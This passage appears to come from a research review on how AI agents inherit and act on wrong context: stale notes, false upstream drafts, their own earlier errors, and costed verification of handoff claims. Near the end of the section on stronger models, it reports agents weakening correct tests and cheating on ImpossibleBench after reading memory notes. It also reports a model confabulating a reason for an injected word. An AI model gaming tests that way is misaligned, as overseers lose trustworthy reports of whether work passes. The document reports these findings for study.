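The larger models ignored an ordinary outdated note but were more easily misled by a false date. A separate test showed that they could read the dates correctly. The effect appeared in full once the note was one day newer than the calendar entry. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also responded strongly to the date, while the 1-billion-parameter model barely responded.

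Following the newer note may not be a failure to notice anything. A sensible assistant might well believe a colleague's message about a room if it is dated after the calendar entry. The models were wrong because the experimenters had decided that the calendar was authoritative, which the plain version of the context doesn't make clear. When Hu and Ramachandran labelled both items with their source and date, accuracy rose from 37% to 90% for the 4B model and from 41% to 95% for the 8B model. The two smaller models improved to only 79% and 72%, and did well only when the outdated note was removed. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect.

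Wrong statements in documents can also mislead models. The smallest model followed the same wrong statement 62% of the time when it appeared as a document, compared with 31% when it appeared as a memory. The largest model showed no significant difference between the two.

### False reports from other agents

A report from another agent can be harder to resist than an old note, because it offers a finished answer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model draft answers to questions and passed each draft to a second model, which had its own evidence, such as retrieved documents or a database description. The mistakes in the drafts occurred naturally. The second model answered each question with and without the draft, so the researchers could see what the draft changed.

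The researchers tested five receiving models on five sets of questions. Of the 2,667 questions that a receiver could answer correctly from its own evidence, it got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the draft. The highest rate for any one model on any one set was 32%. The 11.1% includes questions where the draft was right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. The researchers examined 82 of the changed answers, and 77 repeated the draft's exact mistake.

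In further tests, relabelling the draft as "unverified tool output", removing any mention of where it came from, or telling the receiver to put its evidence first made no detectable difference. On the database questions, GPT-4o-mini changed 2 correct answers to wrong ones when it was simply asked a second time, and 17 when it also saw the draft. The receivers were evidently following the draft's conclusion. Another test reversed that conclusion but kept the draft's format and its references to the evidence. Accuracy fell in all 11 combinations of model and question set tested when a correct conclusion was made wrong, and rose in all 11 when a wrong one was made correct.

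The receiver can't simply ignore drafts, because correct ones help a lot. Removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points on the database questions and by only 1.7 on one set of multi-step questions, while removing a correct draft lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Gong and colleagues calculate that a detector's alarms would have to be right about 66% of the time on the database questions, and 94% on the multi-step ones, before discarding flagged drafts raised accuracy. The detector in the earlier example, whose alarms were right 40% of the time, would lower accuracy on both.

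### An agent's own earlier mistakes

An agent that continues its own work can also inherit its own errors, which seem to make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model has a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At every turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

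If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. The chance falls to one half after

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 34 for p = 0.98. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet its chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 turns, so its accuracy must have declined along the way.

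To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, though larger models mostly avoided this drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. Asking the models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the context reduced it.

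Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This doesn't show that they noticed the errors, because Sinha and colleagues scored whether each new step was right, not whether the model pointed out earlier errors. They also read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. The models may have been unaffected because they largely ignored those answers.

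Reasoning did not help in Laban and Hayashi's *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), where the early mistakes were assumptions about what the user wanted. A simulated user revealed the instructions for tasks such as coding, database queries and school mathematics piece by piece. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions that two melt every 15 minutes is wrong, because the melting makes the answer five hours.

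Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction came one piece at a time. When the models received all the pieces at once, as a list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not explain the drop. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the drop to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then building on that answer when the missing facts arrive.

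One follow-up test comes close to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every piece of the instruction in a single message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, which included its own premature answers.

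Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the models misread what users intend rather than lack the ability to do the task. That could explain why a model makes the wrong assumption at the start, but it less clearly explains why the model keeps the assumption after a complete restatement of the task.

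### Whether a model can disown its words

A model might be able to tell that text in its own answer didn't come from it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident.

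The model could have worked out that "bread" was unintended from the text alone, since the word made no sense there. Lindsey therefore repeated the test, but added the pattern that represents "bread" to the model's internal activity before the point where the word appeared. The model then tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The visible text was identical, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its internal state just before the answer.

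This ability is unlikely to help a successor much. The model was asked directly whether the word was a mistake, which is more of a hint than most agents get. After compaction, the internal activity behind the original work is also gone. The successor reads the summary as new text, so it has no earlier intention to compare it with.

### A clean record of a world that is still wrong

Sinha and colleagues' results suggest deleting old mistakes from the context so that the agent doesn't repeat them. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this backfires when the error persists outside the context. A running total exists only in the conversation, but an agent's mistakes can also change files and databases, and editing the conversation doesn't undo those changes.

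One experiment began with 319 saved situations in which an agent filling in something like a weekly plan had entered a wrong value. Another model then took over. When the record included a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, the successor got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content. In another version, the researchers rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan. The successor's score fell to 44%, from 50% with the unedited record. The correct value was in the context in both versions, but the rewritten record gave the successor no reason to think that anything needed fixing.

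The second experiment resembles the "Backup complete" example. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it changed data in a simulated app. They either kept the tool's message that the change had succeeded or replaced it with a failure message, and separately restored the data to its state before or after the change. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the successor completed, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

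| Message in the record | Change missing from the data | Change present in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28 | 49 |
| Failure | 45 | 38 |

A false report of success lowered the next agent's performance by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 11. An agent that always inspected the data would do about equally well with either message. The failure message specified that no data had changed, while the success message could be vague, so the two differed in specificity as well as truth. Six more models were tested, and in at least six of the eight, the effect of the message depended on the true state of the data.

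False success messages may be rare in practice. In the original app runs, all 72 changes reported as successful had happened. But a success message can be accurate even when the saved value is wrong. In the planning task, agents said they were finished in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of these the plan contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as saved.

### Why agents follow wrong context

An agent might follow a false statement because it assumes its context is true, because it tends to stay consistent with what it wrote before, or because nothing prompts it to doubt the statement. These explanations predict different results, so the experiments above can partly distinguish between them.

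Models seem to accept what they read unless something clearly outweighs it, rather than presuming that everything in their context is true. If they presumed that, they would have no way to choose between the calendar and the outdated note, yet all but the smallest of Hu and Ramachandran's models chose the calendar every time when the note was plain. Gong and colleagues' receivers also kept most of their correct answers. Accepting context by default is reasonable for an agent whose context is mostly right, and giving up that default would reduce accuracy, as removing correct drafts did.

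A tendency to stay consistent with earlier text explains the errors in the running totals well, since removing the earlier turns reduced them. It also fits GPT-4o's trouble after a full restatement. But it can't explain why receivers adopt another agent's mistake. In one of Gong and colleagues' tests, the receiver wrote down its own answer before it saw the draft. If it mainly stayed consistent with its own text, it should have kept that answer, but writing the answer first gave no protection against wrong drafts.

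The evidence that agents lack a cue is stronger. Gemini did far better on STALE when asked directly about the outdated fact, and a note naming the mistake helped the successor agents in Pakhomov and colleagues' study. Gong and colleagues found that telling receivers exactly where the draft had gone wrong helped most, a general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help at all. A contradiction in the context can also be a cue, but an agent may never compare the two statements. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen models and found only weak links from the new remark back to the old one. The models seemed to weigh the two remarks only when a question arrived, if at all. This analysis used small samples and can't establish the cause.

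Whoever supplies a specific cue must already know where the error is, so these results don't provide a way to find errors. They do suggest that a general warning like "treat this summary with caution" will help much less than a specific one like "the log shows that the backup started, not that it finished".

### Whether stronger models notice more

Stronger models are better at recognising a contradiction when the evidence is explicit. On STALE, the larger model in each family scored higher: 31.3% against 14.6% for Qwen, 55.2% against 22.4% for Gemini, and 15.7% for GPT-5.4 against 9.8% for its smallest version. The order is less predictable between families, since GPT-5.4 scored half as much as a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. All these models date from March 2026 or earlier.

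Making models larger did not protect them from a history full of errors. Long reasoning protected models in the running-total task but not in conversations with missing information, possibly because a model can recompute the total from the dictionary, whereas a wrong assumption about what the user wants becomes part of how the model understands the task. Laban and Hayashi also found that reasoning models wrote answers 33% longer than other models, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

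Newer models still leave many errors uncorrected. Even GPT-6 Astra corrected only a minority of the wrong facts it inherited in Liu's chains of notes, although it could test them by playing.

A misleading note can also do more harm when a model is better at using context. Hu and Ramachandran's larger models understood the false dates and were misled by them. Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) report a similar pattern in *The Memory Trap*, with notes that contained nothing false. Agents wrote the notes while repairing outdated software tests. On later jobs, the notes led agents to weaken correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating. The increase was larger for the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models. To avoid the mistake, an agent would have had to notice that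 a true note about one job didn't apply to the next.

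## Deciding which inherited claims to verify

A false line in a handoff note usually reads just like a true one, so an agent that checks only suspicious claims will miss most of the errors. It has to check some claims that look fine, but it can't check them all. At three minutes per claim, a note with 40 claims would take two hours to check, and a long task can produce many such notes.

### What a link to the source can do

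Many memory systems store each claim with a provenance link to the record it came from. The link makes checking easier because the agent can open that record instead of searching a whole log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, treats each memory as evidence whose origin, updates and later influence people should be able to inspect.

A link shows where a claim came from, but not whether it still holds. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, which can still be traced after the booking is cancelled. Its system therefore also links each statement to any later event that changes whether it applies. In the database migration, a link from "Backup complete" would expose the overstatement by leading to the tool's reply that the backup had started. But if the backup had finished and someone had later deleted the file, the link would lead to a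 real success message and would not reveal the deletion.

Agents also have to follow the provenance links. Nakayashiki writes that "provenance availability is not provenance use" and tests this directly in a study of outdated constraints.

### Six memories and two checks

Each agent in the study runs marketing experiments for a fictional software company. It inherits six one-line memories, each with a link to an archived source. A competitor has started selling at low prices, and fewer new customers are finishing their setup. The agent has to choose among five responses and may open two of the six sources before choosing.

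One memory contains a report that promotional pricing brought in 31% more new accounts but lowered renewals by 12 points, along with a warning against repeating the promotion. In half of the episodes, a later analysis has traced the drop in renewals to a mistake in the original figures and approved discounts, but the memory doesn't include it. If the agent requests the source, the archive returns the old and new records together, so one check reveals the correction. Three days later the competitor cuts its prices again, and the agent must decide without further checks.

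When a memory contained both a warning and good news, six Claude and GPT-5.6 models opened its source in 20.1% of 900 episodes, and in 23.1% of another 900 with new wording. Choosing two memories at random would have included this one 33.3% of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the warning and kept the good news, the models opened the source in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes, so the warning apparently made them less likely to check.

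Agents that chose their own checks usually followed an inherited warning against discounts even after discounts had become acceptable. They did so in 77.3% of decisions in the first run and 74.7% in the second. In a different scenario, about choosing a supplier, agents also followed the outdated warning in 74.7% of decisions. In the first run of the discount scenario, all 32 agents that opened the source saw the correction and chose the discount, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't open it.

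In one published transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to improve the messages inside the product. It used its two checks on memories about those messages and about customer setup, both of which supported the plan. It cited the pricing memory as a reason to reject discounts but didn't check that memory. Nakayashiki had earlier found that agents tend to check the memories their current plan relies on. A warning may lead an agent to rule out an option, which leaves little reason to check the warning. The study doesn't establish this explanation, but no agent that saw an outdated warning was planning to use the forbidden option when it chose its checks.

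### Redirecting one of the checks

These agents could have ignored the correction because they never saw it or because they didn't believe it. To find out which, Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two choices with the source of the outdated memory. The table shows the percentage of decisions that followed the current record.

| Run | Agent's own two checks | One check redirected | Gain in points |
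|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing, first run | 23 | 97 | 74.0 |
| Pricing, new wording | 25 | 98 | 72.7 |
| Choosing a supplier | 25 | 87 | 61.3 |
| Choosing a supplier, corrected text | 24 | 97 | 73.3 |
| Pricing, conditions in mixed order | 16 | 97 | 80.7 |
| Pricing, ten other models | 37 | 99 | 62.0 |

Almost every agent that saw the correction followed it, so the failures came from not opening the source that contained it. The gain was smaller in the first supplier run because of a flaw in the scenario, which allowed three days to change suppliers when an earlier change had taken six weeks. Gains also depended on how often each model missed the source without help. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 always missed it without help and gained 88 points, while Sonnet 5 missed it 24% of the time and gained 16.

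Nakayashiki could redirect a check only by knowing which memory was out of date, and a deployed system with that knowledge could simply correct the memory. The result therefore shows how much two well-chosen checks could achieve, but not how an agent should choose them. The agent also received the replacement record first and without requesting it, which might have made the record more persuasive. When Nakayashiki delivered a different record in this way, decisions improved by only 7.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

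The study doesn't show how often real warnings go out of date. If they rarely do, leaving them unchecked may be reasonable. The agents also had to pick their checks before the competitor's second price cut made a discount more attractive, so their choices look worse in hindsight than they did at the time.

### Larger budgets, dates and written rules

A larger budget helped. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent's choices included the pricing memory's source. The last column shows the gain, in points, from redirecting one check.

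| Checks allowed | Random choice | Agent's choice | Gain from redirecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 5.3 | not tested |
| 2 | 33.3 | 17.0 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 41.7 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 88.7 | 10.7 |

The agents gave the warning a low priority, but most verified it once they had spare checks. An agent with hundreds of memories will rarely be able to open the sources for two thirds of them.

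In a separate experiment, Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory. Three of the six sources had a newer record, including the one that withdrew the warning. Agents chose that source 15.3% of the time with the dates and 19.3% without them. The interval for the difference runs from a fall of 11.3 points to a rise of 3.3, so a small effect in either direction is possible. The dates led agents to check a memory about simplifying signup more often, but its newer record only confirmed the old one. The instructions told agents that the archive would return the "original" record, which may have made the dates seem less important.

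A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that "state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions" worked much better. Nakayashiki tested it with three memories that contained such limits, only one of them outdated. With two checks, agents reached the outdated memory's source 99.7% of the time, up from 10.0%, and the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar instruction to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

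The rule can't distinguish an outdated limit from a current one. With a single check, agents chose the right source 43.7% of the time, not far above the 33.3% expected from picking one of the three limits at random. With two checks, they nearly always chose the same pair, which happened to include the outdated memory. That memory also concerned the most tempting option. If it had concerned an option no agent was considering, agents following the rule could have checked the wrong sources.

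The wording of such an instruction can also affect models in opposite ways. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, allowed agents one check and added a line to the inherited memories about what to verify first. Six models chose the intended source in 1.7% of episodes without the line, 56.2% when the line contained only the memory's identifier, and 91.2% when it instead described "a record that could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take".

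Claude Opus 5 followed the bare identifier at most once in 40 episodes and always followed the description. In each of three runs where the line contained both, it chose the source in at most 3 of 40 episodes. The GPT-5.6 models followed all three versions. On nine other models, the description's advantage over the identifier shrank to 7.2 points, with an interval that reached zero. In a test that continued to a final decision, the description moved Opus 5 towards the current record but moved Claude Fable 5.1 away from it. Nakayashiki doesn't claim to know why. Developers would have to test any such sentence on the model they plan to use.

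### When a check is worth its cost

A preference for prohibitions is a rough guide to which mistakes would be serious. A more general rule compares the loss a check is likely to prevent with the effort it takes. Let p be the probability that the claim is wrong, s the probability that the check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong claim, and c the effort of checking.

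An agent that acts without checking has an expected loss of pL. If it checks first, it pays c and suffers the loss only when the claim is wrong and the check misses the error, so its expected cost is c + p(1 − s)L. Checking is therefore the better choice when

p × s × L > c.

Suppose an inherited claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a three-minute check would reveal 90% of errors. If acting on a false claim would waste 400 minutes, the check saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 400 = 18 minutes on average and is worth making. If the mistake would waste only 20 minutes, the check saves 0.9 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. The break-even loss is 3 / (0.05 × 0.9), or about 67 minutes.

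A provenance link helps mainly by lowering c. With the same p and s and a possible loss of 100 minutes, a check saves 4.5 minutes on average. The check is worth doing if a link takes the agent to the right line in one minute, but not if the agent has to search a log for ten minutes.

In the database example, suppose that one backup in 20 fails and that rebuilding the lost data would take two working weeks, or 4,800 minutes. Reading the log takes one minute and reveals 80% of failures. Opening the backup file and counting its rows takes ten minutes and reveals 98%. Assume that the row count is just as good at finding failures that the log misses. The expected costs, including any remaining loss, are:

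| What the agent does before deleting the old database | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 |
| Reads the log | 49 |
| Counts the rows | 15 |
| Reads the log, then counts the rows if the log looks fine | 12 |

The best plan uses both checks. After a clean log, the probability of failure drops from 5% to about 1%, but 1% of 4,800 minutes is 48 minutes, which still justifies ten more minutes of checking. Whether "Backup complete" is worth checking depends on what the agent does next. If it only had to mention the backup in a status report, and a mistake would take five minutes to correct, reading the log would take one minute and save 0.2 minutes on average.

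Checking an inherited claim is also useful only if the agent would change its plan on finding an error. For example, reading a log before deleting a database doesn't help if the agent will delete the database whatever the log contains.

The rule may also explain why the dates and the sentence in Nakayashiki's study had such different effects. A newer source record makes it more likely that a memory is out of date, which raises p. But two of the three newer records confirmed the old memory, and the dates didn't show which mistake would matter. The sentence directed agents to memories that could make them reject a good option, where L was high. When the budget is too small for every check, an agent can rank the checks by p × s × L / c, but it needs at least a rough idea of both p and L to do so.

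### Going ahead, checking or declining

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method called action-conditioned verification. In its main example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent should probably use the address without checking it when sending routine printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. A score based only on the memory can't distinguish the two cases, because the memory is the same in both.

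They also let the agent decline to act, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose that declining costs 60 minutes of delay, that the claim again has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that a three-minute check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If the check confirms the claim, the chance of an error falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.6%.

If the check contradicts the claim, the chance that the claim is wrong rises to about 32%. With these numbers, the agent should go ahead without checking if a mistake would waste less than about 250 minutes, check first if it would waste between 250 and 9,700 minutes, and decline without checking if it would waste more. At 20,000 minutes, even the 0.6% chance of error that remains when the check supports the claim means an expected loss of 116 minutes, which is more than the agent would lose by declining.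 No result would justify going ahead, so running the check would waste time.

The lower threshold is 250 minutes rather than 67 because of false alarms. The check contradicts the claim 14% of the time, and about two thirds of those contradictions are wrong. When a mistake would waste a few hundred minutes, the agent declines after each contradiction and loses an hour.

### Claims that share a check

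An action often depends on several claims. For example, deleting an old database is safe only if the backup finished, the file is readable and the copy includes the latest changes. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, an error in any of them would waste 200 minutes, and a three-minute check of one claim catches 90% of errors in it. Checking one claim then prevents an average loss of 1.8 minutes but takes three, so no single claim is worth checking on its own.

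If one check covers all three claims and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The check now saves 5.3 minutes on average and is worth making. But if a single event, such as a full disk, would make all three false, the chance of an error is still only 1%, and the check isn't worth making.

Some checks are useful only together. For example, an agent may consider it too risky to delete an old database until it has confirmed both that the backup is good and that nobody is still writing to the database. Confirming only one of these wouldn't change its decision, so a program that values checks one at a time will give each a value of zero and run neither.

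Wang and colleagues' system, AMV-Guard, examines each action that would change something outside the agent. It uses a language model and a set of rules about the available tools to list the claims the action depends on. It estimates the chance that each claim is wrong, runs the check with the largest expected benefit, then updates its estimates and decides again. If no single check appears worthwhile, it looks for a pair that would be useful together. In development tests on ToolSandbox, a set of simulated phone tasks, the system allowed 17% of safe actions without this search for pairs and 100% with it.

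The table compares the full system with simpler policies on ToolSandbox and on AppWorld's simulated apps. The fixed-selection policy uses the same estimates but doesn't choose again after seeing a result. Cost is the average cost of checking per task, in the benchmarks' own units, and the other figures are percentages.

| Test and policy | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions allowed | Cost | Tasks completed |
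|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, no checks | 66.7 | 100 | 0 | 68.2 |
| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7 | 100 | 1.98 | 74.6 |
| ToolSandbox, fixed selection | 0 | 100 | 1.84 | 72.3 |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0 | 100 | 1.22 | 73.9 |
| AppWorld, no checks | 19.0 | 100 | 0 | 35.5 |
| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3 | 54.7 | 5.60 | 11.0 |
| AppWorld, fixed selection | 8.4 | 72.6 | 2.66 | 30.5 |
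| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9 | 70.5 | 2.09 | 28.0 |

AMV-Guard reduced the overhead of checking by 33.9% on ToolSandbox and 21.3% on AppWorld, compared with the fixed selection. The figure of zero harmful actions on ToolSandbox excludes cases where the agent had initially chosen the wrong action. When those and other planning errors are counted, 7.0% of runs ended in harm. Two thirds of the actions in that test would have been harmful without a check because the researchers had deliberately changed the facts behind them. The reduction in overhead could be quite different in ordinary work, where most memories are presumably still true.

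The AppWorld experiment is a weaker test of the method. Wang and colleagues combined everything an action depended on into one claim with one check, so the system never had to choose between overlapping checks. With only 200 episodes per policy, the differences between AMV-Guard and the fixed selection could also be due to chance.

The evidence on overlapping checks comes mainly from 2,000 constructed cases. In those cases, deciding again after each result raised the share of actions completed safely from 77.4% to 81.5%, at a slightly higher cost. The system models dependence between claims crudely, because it applies a check's single yes-or-no result to every claim the check covers, even if only one is false.

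### Where the probability could come from

The rule requires a value for p, and a model's own confidence is a poor source. When AMV-Guard used raw confidence scores, it ran no checks and approved 99.2% of actions, including nearly all the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict errors from features such as a memory's age, its source, how many other entries supported or contradicted it, and the raw confidence. Using these estimates, the system approved all the safe actions and none of the harmful ones. When the statistical model was trained on only a tenth of the data, the system approved some harmful actions and blocked 14% of the safe ones. The training data must come from past cases in which someone knows whether the memory was right, and few developers will have thousands of those.

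Past failure rates are a simpler source. A company that runs backups every night knows roughly how often they fail. For facts that change over time, Gu recommends taking into account how long it has been since someone last verified them. If a fact changes on average once every T days, the chance that it has changed after t days is about

p = 1 − e^(−t/T).

For a person who moves house every five years on average, a sixty-day-old address has about a 3% chance of being out of date. Taken literally, the recorded confidence of 0.72 would mean a 28% chance of error. A three-minute check that reveals 90% of errors saves time on average if using a wrong address would waste more than about 100 minutes at the 3% estimate, or 12 minutes at the 28% estimate. The formula covers only facts that were correct when they were stored, but a summary can also contain an error from the start.

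A result's age is a weak guide to whether it needs rechecking when a single event can make it irrelevant. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a system that stores the outcome of each check with the exact version of what was checked and the versions of everything the outcome depends on, such as a program's components. If a program passed its tests with version 2 of a library and the agent now finds version 3, the agent has a specific reason to doubt the stored pass, even if the tests ran an hour ago.

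An agent often doesn't need an accurate p, only whether it exceeds c / (sL), the threshold above which a check is worthwhile. For the backup log, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 4,800), or about one in 3,800. Few agents could justify that much confidence in a line from a summary, so the agent should read the log whether it thinks failures happen one time in 20 or one in 500. For a mistake that would waste 20 minutes, a three-minute check is worthwhile only if p is above 17%. Better estimates of p matter most between these extremes.

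### The cost of checking too much

If each of the 40 claims in a note has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste 20 minutes, checking them all takes 120 minutes and saves 36. False alarms do further harm, because the agent may repeat good work or refuse a safe action. On AppWorld, the policy that checked everything blocked almost half of the safe actions, and the share of completed tasks fell from 35.5% to 11.0%. However, it approved the fewest harmful actions of any policy in the table.

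When checks are limited, making one now can also prevent a more important one later. Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, studied agents with standing instructions, such as releasing an order once a supplier's website shows that it has passed inspection. The agent has to keep checking the website, and every check counts against a shared limit, but one check can serve several instructions that depend on the same source.

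One method trains a simple statistical model to predict whether a check would improve the agent's current decision, then ranks the promising checks by score per unit of cost. On a benchmark of simulated seven-day weeks, it kept at least 99.9% of the quality that agents reached without a limit, while making 42% to 54% fewer checks. Because the model learns from past cases which checks were useful, it doesn't need separate estimates of p and s.

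Choosing the best check at each moment was no longer enough when the limit was very tight, such as 10 or 21 checks when looking at every relevant source would take about 209. Di and colleagues trained another version to learn when to save checks for later, using the best schedules they could calculate after each simulated week ended. It scored 1.9 to 2.6 points higher out of 100 than the best fixed schedule with the same limit. The gain is small, and an agent with enough checks doesn't need this planning.

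## Reviewing one's own work without new evidence

In self-review, a model re-examines its own output without new evidence. This takes only another query to the model, so an agent can do it even when a limited budget restricts how many files and sources it can open. An external check also gives the model new information, such as test output, a file or a search result.

An agent can find an error by reviewing its own work only if the task, the text and its knowledge are enough to show that something is wrong. It can redo a sum, compare a plan with the user's instructions, or notice that two paragraphs disagree. But it can't tell by rereading whether a backup finished, or whether the note it copied a figure from was correct.

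### Repairs and damage

A review can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose that a share a of a model's first answers is right, and that review repairs a share r of the wrong answers and damages a share b of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)r − ab.

Take a = 0.8, r = 0.2 and b = 0.06. Out of 1,000 answers, review repairs 40 of the 200 wrong ones and damages 48 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy falls by 0.8 points. This happens even though the model is more than three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a right one. Review raises accuracy only if

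a < r / (r + b),

which is about 77% in this example. An accurate model has few errors to repair and many right answers to lose, so the same repair and damage rates can help a weak model and harm a strong one.

Even when a model is told where its mistakes are, whether correction helps depends on its starting accuracy. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested this kind of correction on puzzles about people swapping objects. When told where its mistakes were, the model fixed 43.9% of its wrong answers and lost 6.7% of its right ones, all of which it had reached through faulty reasoning. At these rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 6.7% figure is uncertain because it represents only three of 45 right answers.

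Further rounds of review don't escape this limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) analyses a model that sees only its latest answer each time, so that r and b stay the same for a given question. The chance of a right answer after round t + 1 is then

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − b) + (1 − aₜ)r,

and it converges on r / (r + b). With the rates above, a model that starts at 60% climbs towards 77%, and one that starts at 90% sinks towards it.

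### Asking for a critique

The simplest method takes three queries. The model answers the question, reviews its answer, and answers again with the review in its context. One prompt in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes the instruction "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." Self-Refine, a well-known method from the same year, repeats the review and revision several times.

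On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, five models without long reasoning reviewed their own answers and made 342 worse and only 233 better. The mistakes they fixed were most often wrong formulas (28.6%), calculation errors (25.1%), conceptual errors (24.2%) and misreadings of the question (15.2%). In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a problem that didn't exist. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually repeated it.

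The wording of a review request affects how many answers a model changes. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gave 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same first answers to yes-or-no reading questions. Average accuracy fell with all five. A neutral instruction did the least damage, while instructions that pushed the models harder to switch answers increased new errors more than corrections.

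Another method, Chain-of-Verification, replaces the general critique with specific questions. The model drafts an answer, writes a question to test each claim in the draft, answers those questions separately, and then revises the draft. For example, a draft list of composers born in Vienna might include Brahms, who lived there. When asked only where Brahms was born, the same model may correctly answer "Hamburg". The method can therefore reveal errors that the model makes in a long answer but not when asked a single question. If the model answers "Vienna" to that question too, the check will confirm the error.

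*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured both rates for this method on three difficult sets of questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. By the formula, the method would raise accuracy for any model that had the same rates and started below about 84%.

### Comparing several answers

A model can also answer the same question several times, with some randomness in each attempt, and take the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. It reveals occasional slips, because a model that makes a mistake in one attempt may avoid it in the others.

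Voting often makes better use of extra responses than discussion. When Huang and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to an early version of GPT-3.5, it got 76.7% right with one response and 88.2% with a vote over nine. Three copies of the model that criticised each other's answers over two rounds also used nine responses, but scored only 83.0%. A fair test of self-review therefore has to compare it with a vote over the same number of responses.

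A vote also makes consistent errors more likely to be chosen. Suppose each attempt is independent and the wrong attempts all give the same answer. A vote over nine attempts is then right 73% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. A model that has misunderstood the question or holds a false belief will usually give the same wrong answer in most of its attempts.

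*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes a method that combines sampling with review. The model revises each of its attempts before a vote decides the final answer. Accuracy doesn't have to fall even if the revisions damage more attempts than they repair, because the right answer can still win the vote after losing some of the attempts that supported it.

Counting votes is harder when answers are whole sentences, since two sentences can have the same meaning without sharing many words. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning instead. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the procedure:

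1. The model answers the question K times.
2. A second, smaller language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. For each group k, a program calculates pₖ, the share of the K answers that belong to it.
4. The program then computes H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Suppose we ask a model ten times what year a bridge opened. If all ten answers give 1931, the entropy H is 0. If five give 1931, three give 1932 and two give 1935, H is about 1.03, using natural logarithms. H reaches its maximum of about 2.30 when all ten answers give different years.

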